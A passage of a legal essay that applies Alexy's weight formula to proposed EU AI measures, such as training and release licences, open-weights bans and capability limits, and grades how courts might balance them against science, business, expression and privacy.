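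A training licence costs a developer money and delays its training run, but the developer can get permission. This is a moderate burden on the freedom to conduct a business, so I = 2. That freedom also gets W = 2, because judges let legislatures restrict it fairly freely. The burden is certain, so R = 1, and the product is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4.

A capability limit forbids some experiments whatever precautions the researchers take, so it gets I = 4 for science. Giving science W = 4, the same as life, is generous to the researchers and makes the product 16.

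| Measure, and what the aim would lose without it | Danger not evidently false | Danger plausible | Evidence reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training licence against business; the aim would lose much (I = 4) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Capability limit against science; the aim would lose much (I = 4) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Training licence against business; the aim would lose little (I = 1) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Capability limit against science; the aim would lose little (I = 1) | 16 | 8 | 4 |

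In the first row, the state wins or may choose, however weak the evidence is. In the second row, it can at best tie, and only if the evidence is reliable. The same danger can therefore justify a licence without justifying a limit.

The second row depends heavily on the abstract weight of science. With W = 2, the results would be 2, 1 and 1/2, and the legislature could adopt a limit based on plausible evidence. If a court accepted that science was at stake at all, it might well prefer this lower weight for a company that was scaling up a product.

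Under Alexy's second law of balancing, a heavier restriction needs more certain premises. The German judges who dealt with CERN's collider said that a greater possible harm calls for action at a lower probability. These principles conflict when applied to a capability limit, which is a heavy restriction meant to prevent an enormous harm. The formula lets them offset each other, but only if somebody can grade the harm and the evidence separately.

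R also doesn't measure the probability of harm. Suppose physicists established beyond doubt that an experiment had a one in a hundred million chance of killing everyone. R would be 1 because the premise is perfectly reliable. If the judges set I = 4 because everyone might die, they would treat a remote danger as certain. The low probability has to reduce I, which should reflect how much the restriction lowers the expected harm.

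### If Europe acts alone

This makes it harder to justify I = 4 for a European law. If the EU blocks a training run in Finland, the developer may train the same model in Texas, and a criminal anywhere can then use it against a Finnish hospital. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptical members of the European Parliament made a related point about von der Leyen's pledge when they noted that most leading developers are based outside Europe. If the danger would be about the same without the European rule, the aim's I is 1.

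In the lower half of the table, a training licence now violates the freedom to conduct a business unless the evidence is reliable, in which case the result is a tie. A capability limit fails by a wide margin at every level of evidence.

The grade of 1 is probably too low for some measures. Security conditions for European data centres protect the models stored there against theft, regardless of what happens outside Europe. A release licence also affects foreign developers who want European customers, and they may change their training methods to keep access to the market. A European pause on training is the clearest case for I = 1, because it is the easiest measure for a developer to avoid by moving.

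If judges assess each government's law alone, each law can have I = 1, and then no government may restrict training, even if all the laws together would have I = 4. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the European Court of Human Rights did not accept that Switzerland was excused because one country's emissions hardly affect the climate. A European government would cite that reasoning, but the case concerned a state that had done too little, so it doesn't establish that a state may burden a right heavily for a negligible benefit.

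If the other countries with leading laboratories agreed to the same limit, the aim's I might rise from 1 to 4, which would divide every result in the lower half of the table by four, even if the European law stayed the same. The Commission's work on such an international agreement therefore matters for the legality of a future limit as well as for its effectiveness.

### Would other numbers give other answers?

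"Light", "moderate" and "serious" are ranks. They show which of two burdens is heavier but not how many times heavier, which multiplication requires. *On Apples and Oranges*, part of a debate with the legal scholar Niels Petersen, discusses which kind of scale Alexy's three grades are closer to.

The choice of numbers for the grades can decide a case. If the grades were 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 4, the burden of the training licence on business would still be 2 × 2 = 4. But the aim would be worth 3 × 3 × 1/4 = 2.25 on the weakest evidence, and the result would rise from 1 to about 1.8. The licence would go from lawful to unlawful, even though the assessments of the burden, the danger and the evidence had not changed. The result for the capability limit would stay the same, because its grades are the same as the aim's.

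Alexy doubles the numbers because he thinks a right should become disproportionately stronger as the restriction becomes more severe. His example is a life sentence for throwing a cigar stub into the street, which ought to fail by a huge margin. That is a sensible reason for making the steps grow, but not for choosing a factor of exactly two. A result of 1/4 or 4 is therefore fairly informative, while a result near 1 may only reflect the choice of scale.

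### Extinction on a scale that stops at four

The scale also stops at "serious" (I = 4), so a cyberattack that kills 10,000 people gets the same grade as human extinction. Somebody who wants a capability limit mainly to prevent extinction would find this absurd, with some justification.

Alexy allows a finer scale of nine steps, from 1 to 256, which divides each of the three grades into three. Extinction could then get 256 and an attack on hospitals perhaps 64. If R still cannot fall below 1/4, a speculative extinction risk weighs 256 × 1/4 = 64, as much as a well-proven attack on hospitals. But if R also has nine steps and falls to 1/256, the speculative risk weighs 1, the same as a trivial harm. The argument over extinction would depend on how many grades of doubt the judges recognise, which no constitution specifies.

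He rejects still finer scales because judges must give reasons for their grades, and nobody can explain what a "seriously slightly moderate" burden would be. Rejecting them also rules out counting expected deaths without an upper limit.

The alternative, an uncapped scale, has a worse problem. About 8 billion people are alive, so a one in a million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, and few claims about business or research would outweigh that. Even a one in a billion chance means eight. If the government also counts a trillion people who might live in the future, that same one in a billion chance adds a thousand expected deaths. Nobody can measure whether the true chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion, but the difference hardly matters on an uncapped scale, because the government can always make up for a smaller chance by assuming more future people.

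Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imagined unarmed mugger who promises his victim a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money. Developers could similarly claim that the delayed model had a one in a billion chance of saving humanity from an asteroid. The side that imagined the larger stakes would then win the case.

European law already has a partial remedy in *Pfizer*, which excludes purely hypothetical risks. In the formula, such a risk gets R = 0, a grade that Alexy's scale lacks, so its weight is zero however grave the harm. A court could first ask whether independent scientists have described a credible path to the catastrophe, and only then give the harm the highest grade. This test would exclude invented dangers, but extinction, once it passed, would count for little more than any other mass death. That seems tolerable in court, because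 judges cannot check estimates of very small probabilities. A legislature may still give extinction more attention when it decides how to use its discretion.

### Do burdens on several rights add up?

An AI law can restrict business, expression and privacy at the same time. Alexy notes that cases with more than two principles need an extended formula and leaves that formula to another essay. The simplest extension would add up the products.

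Suppose a release licence delays sales (2 × 2 = 4), slightly reduces people's means of expression (1 × 4 = 4) and requires identity checks (1 × 4 = 4). Against a plausible danger worth 8, a licence that imposed only one of these burdens would be lawful, because the burden would weigh half as much as the danger (4 ÷ 8 = 0.5). This licence is unlawful because its three burdens together outweigh the danger (12 ÷ 8 = 1.5).

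Adding up the burdens on different rights risks counting the same loss more than once. A developer that loses €100 million in sales can describe the loss as a restriction of business, property, expression and science, but it has lost the money only once. The government can do the same by listing life, health and public security as three aims when all three refer to the same deaths. A court that wanted to add burdens would have to count each loss once, however many rights it restricts. The case for adding is strongest when the losses are different, such as the developer's lost sales and a user's lost privacy.

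European courts usually examine rights one at a time, or group those that protect much the same interest, as the General Court did with Bayer's freedom to conduct a business and its right to property. The German Constitutional Court came closer to adding rights together in 2005, in the case of a suspect whom police had filmed, wiretapped and tracked by GPS in one investigation. It rejected his complaint but warned that surveillance measures that are acceptable individually can become excessive in combination.

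By analogy, a developer could object to the combined burden of AI Act duties, a training licence, a release licence and an export control, even if none of them alone burdened it much. This version of the argument is stronger than invoking several rights against one measure, because each new duty adds to the burden. It would be strongest for a small developer that had to prove the same facts to four authorities.

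### Should judges weigh rights at all?

*Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* divides the main criticism of balancing into complaints that it binds the state too little and complaints that it binds the state too much. Three well-known critics mostly fear that balancing leaves rights too weak.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that a right loses its strict priority once judges may weigh it like any policy goal. He also thought that judges have no rational standards for this weighing, and that the result can only be more or less adequate, rather than right or wrong.

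*Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* (Alexy, 2003) uses a German case to answer the charge that balancing rights is arbitrary. The satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple", and a court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court regarded the award as a serious restriction of free expression because it might deter the magazine from working as before. The court rejected damages for the first phrase, which was part of a running joke about surnames and harmed the officer moderately at most. The award could stand for the second phrase because it humiliated him. The court had a reason for how seriously it graded each restriction or harm, and others could dispute that reason and show the judgment to be wrong if the grade was.

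Alexy's reply to Habermas's fire wall objection is that rights grow disproportionately stronger as restrictions become more severe, until hardly any reason can justify the restriction. This is convincing in a case about a magazine but much less reassuring for AI, because the reasons for a restriction gain weight in the same way. On the nine-step scale, the most severe restriction imaginable and extinction both count as 256, so with equal abstract weights and reliable evidence the result is 1, a tie. Rights facing the most severe restriction would therefore outweigh any ordinary aim, but might not outweigh preventing extinction.

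The Greek legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis, in *Proportionality*, calls the method a "misguided quest for precision and objectivity" and wants courts to discuss the moral questions directly. In *Total Freedom* he adds that the method treats human rights like any other interest. For example, a regulator might delay one laboratory's licence by a week because its director criticised the minister. A formula that grades burdens would give the delay little weight because the burden is light, even though the reason for it is outrageous.

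Alexy could reply that punishing a critic is not a legitimate aim, so the measure fails before anyone weighs it. He could also point out that judges need moral arguments to choose the grades. Kai Möller, in *"Balancing as reasoning" and the problems of legally unaided adjudication*, mostly agrees with Tsakyrakis but keeps the word "balancing". For Möller, balancing privacy and security just means making a moral argument about how much of each to protect.

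Francisco Urbina's book *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017) rejects weighing rights against public interests. *Rights in the Balance* (Mathews 2017) explains Urbina's example of a buyer choosing between a large, ugly house and a small, pretty one. He argues that size and beauty have no common measure, so comparing them cannot show the buyer which house is better overall. On this view, a judge has the same problem when comparing a scientist's freedom with public safety. Urbina adds that rights are about what each person is entitled to, which maximising the total good does not take into account.

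Alexy had already answered a similar objection by arguing that judges compare how important each thing is for the constitution, which gives them a common point of view. Urbina thinks this leaves the problem unsolved, because importance for the constitution is made up of the same incomparable values. Mathews argues from experience that a buyer gives a good reason for choosing a house by saying that it is only slightly less attractive than another but has twice as many bedrooms.

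Mathews seems right about cases where one side clearly matters more. Most people could agree that a two-week wait for a training permit matters less than a well-supported danger to a power grid. Urbina's objection is more troubling for a ten-year capability limit aimed at a disputed risk of extinction, because both the restriction and the possible harm are serious. Alexy's formula may then produce a tie and leave the choice to the legislature. But the tie would result from the formula's crude grades and wouldn't show that the two values are equal.

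Urbina would replace balancing with narrow rights that no government may limit. For example, a researcher might have an absolute right to publish opinions about the dangers of AI but no right to train a very large model. Stacey, in *The Rule of Law Sold Short*, objects that this seems to rely on balancing too. Someone would still have to decide why the right covers the opinion and not the training run, and the reasons would probably be much the same as those used in balancing.

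### Does the essence set a stop?

The essence clause in Article 52(1) of the Charter resembles Urbina's narrow absolute rights. If the essence is a fixed core, a court checks whether the law violates it before weighing anything, and a law that does fails even if its aim scores I = 4, W = 4 and R = 1. If the essence is only the point where a restriction would fail balancing anyway, preventing a large enough catastrophe might still justify the restriction.

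The text favours the first reading, since it requires respect for the essence of rights and mentions proportionality separately. Frederick Schauer's criticism of Alexy in *Balancing, Subsumption, and the Constraining Role of Legal Text* supports taking that wording seriously. Schauer accepts that balancing can be rational, but thinks Alexy is too quick to merge it with interpreting a written text, since a judge may weigh interests rationally without any external constraint.

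The essence of these rights, their fixed core, would rule out a law that gave the authorities general access to everybody's conversations with AI models, and probably one that told scientists which conclusions to reach. These are also the restrictions that a government might be most tempted to justify by citing the risk of extinction. The essence would be much less likely to rule out a capability limit, because scientists and companies could continue working with smaller models. For most of the measures at issue, protecting rights therefore still depends on weighing.

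### The five measures graded

The next table gives the intensity of each restriction, with 0 for a negligible one. It assumes a simple version of each measure, without exemptions for research. It also assumes that the open-weights ban applies to models above a certain size, that the capability limit lasts for years, and that users can still choose among comparable licensed models. The last row gives the predicted outcome, based on the evidence of late 2026 and assuming that the measure would noticeably reduce the danger.

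| Right | Training licence | Release licence | Open-weights ban | Publication licence | Capability limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 2: large experiments must wait | 2: outside researchers get access late or never | 4: outsiders cannot examine a new model's internals | 4: officials decide whether colleagues may read a result | 4: some experiments become illegal |
| Arts | 0: artists keep their tools | 1: other tools remain | 2: artists cannot adapt new models themselves | 0: it concerns technical results | 1: existing tools remain |
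| Expression | 0: there is nothing to publish yet | 1: people can use other models | 2: it blocks a file with many lawful uses | 4: prior restraint on scientific speech | 1: existing means remain |
| Business | 2: delay and expense | 2 for the wait, 4 for a refusal | 2: selling access stays legal | 1: the company can still use its result | 4: no safety test can lift it |
| Property | 1: the chips have other uses | 1: the developer keeps the model | 1: the owner keeps the file | 0: secrets stay secret | 2: chips and unfinished models lose value |
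| Privacy | 0: there are no users yet | 1 for identity checks, 4 for stored conversations | 1: more people depend on servers that keep logs | 0: there are no users | 0: it needs no data about users |
| **Likely result** | Upheld | Upheld, but not with general storage of conversations | Doubtful | A general scheme fails; a refusal for one very dangerous paper may stand | Probably fails, at least against a strong claim to science |

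A court could easily disagree with some of these grades. The 4 for science under an open-weights ban is the least secure, because researchers would keep existing open models. The grade becomes easier to defend as those models become outdated.

For a publication licence, the strength of the evidence of danger varies from paper to paper. With W = 4 for science, the result is 16 ÷ 8 = 2 if the danger is plausible, and the researcher should win. If reliable evidence shows that a paper would help its readers start a pandemic, the result is 1 and the state may block the paper. A scheme that treats every paper on dangerous abilities alike ignores this difference in evidence.

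A refused release licence is easier to defend than its 4 for business in the table may suggest, because business has an abstract weight of only 2. A plausible danger therefore gives 8 ÷ 8 = 1, and a reliably proven one gives 1/2. Storing everyone's conversations is harder to defend, because privacy has an abstract weight of 4 and the same plausible danger gives 2. A court could strike out the storage condition and leave the rest of the licence in force.

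The prediction for the capability limit is the most open to dispute. EU judges might review the limit as leniently as they review other technical regulation and let the legislature decide all the grades. The limit could then survive a company's complaint that it restricts its business. Judges would be more likely to strike it down if a university showed that the law made a specific, well-planned experiment illegal.

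### How drafters could change a grade

If a research exemption let scientists exceed a capability limit inside a secure facility, the burden on science might fall from 4 to 1. Against a plausible danger, the result would then fall from 2 to 1/2. But a model can also escape from a research laboratory or be stolen from one. If the exemption halved the protection, the aim would be worth 4 instead of 8, and the result would be 1. The security conditions therefore matter as much as the exemption. EU law already has small-scale exceptions of this kind, such as those for authorised research and art in the duty to label deepfakes, which Teichmann mentions in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*.

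**A high threshold.** A training licence that applies only to the very largest runs places almost no burden on universities, which cannot afford such runs, or on most start-ups. The leading companies bear the same burden as they would under a lower threshold. But a smaller model may be just as good at breaking into networks, so a high threshold can also weaken the argument that the licence achieves its aim. A power to require a licence for a smaller model after it fails a test would partly solve this problem.

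Replacing the size threshold with a test of danger would help the open-weights ban most. A ban on publishing every large model scores 16 for restricting science and 8 for preventing a plausible danger, a ratio of 2. If the ban covered only models that had shown dangerous abilities in published tests, researchers could still obtain most new models, so the intensity of the restriction might fall to 2 and the science score to 8. The evidence of danger would also be reliable for each banned model, which would raise the safety score to 16. The ratio would then be 8 ÷ 16 = 1/2.

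Teichmann points out that the AI Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable harm to rights such as privacy, and leaves much of that judgement to standards bodies and regulators. An AI licence would need published pass marks for its tests of hacking or weapons capabilities to avoid being as vague as the Greek redundancy law. These pass marks would not shorten the wait for a licence, but they could prevent a long dispute afterwards.

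An expiry date turns a capability limit into a pause. If the limit lapses after six months, scientists postpone an experiment rather than lose it, and the burden might fall from 4 to 2. The result for a plausible danger is then 1, so the legislature may choose whether to impose the limit. The burden would not stay at 2 if the legislature kept renewing the pause, because by the fourth renewal a doctoral student would have lost the experiment as surely as under a permanent ban.

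The legislature could also adopt a limit now that takes effect only when other countries with leading laboratories apply a similar one. That would address the objection that Europe is acting alone, but the limit would never take effect if those countries never did so.

Compensating a developer for part of its wasted costs could lower the grade for property from 2 to 1, but would do little for a researcher, who has lost an experiment rather than money.
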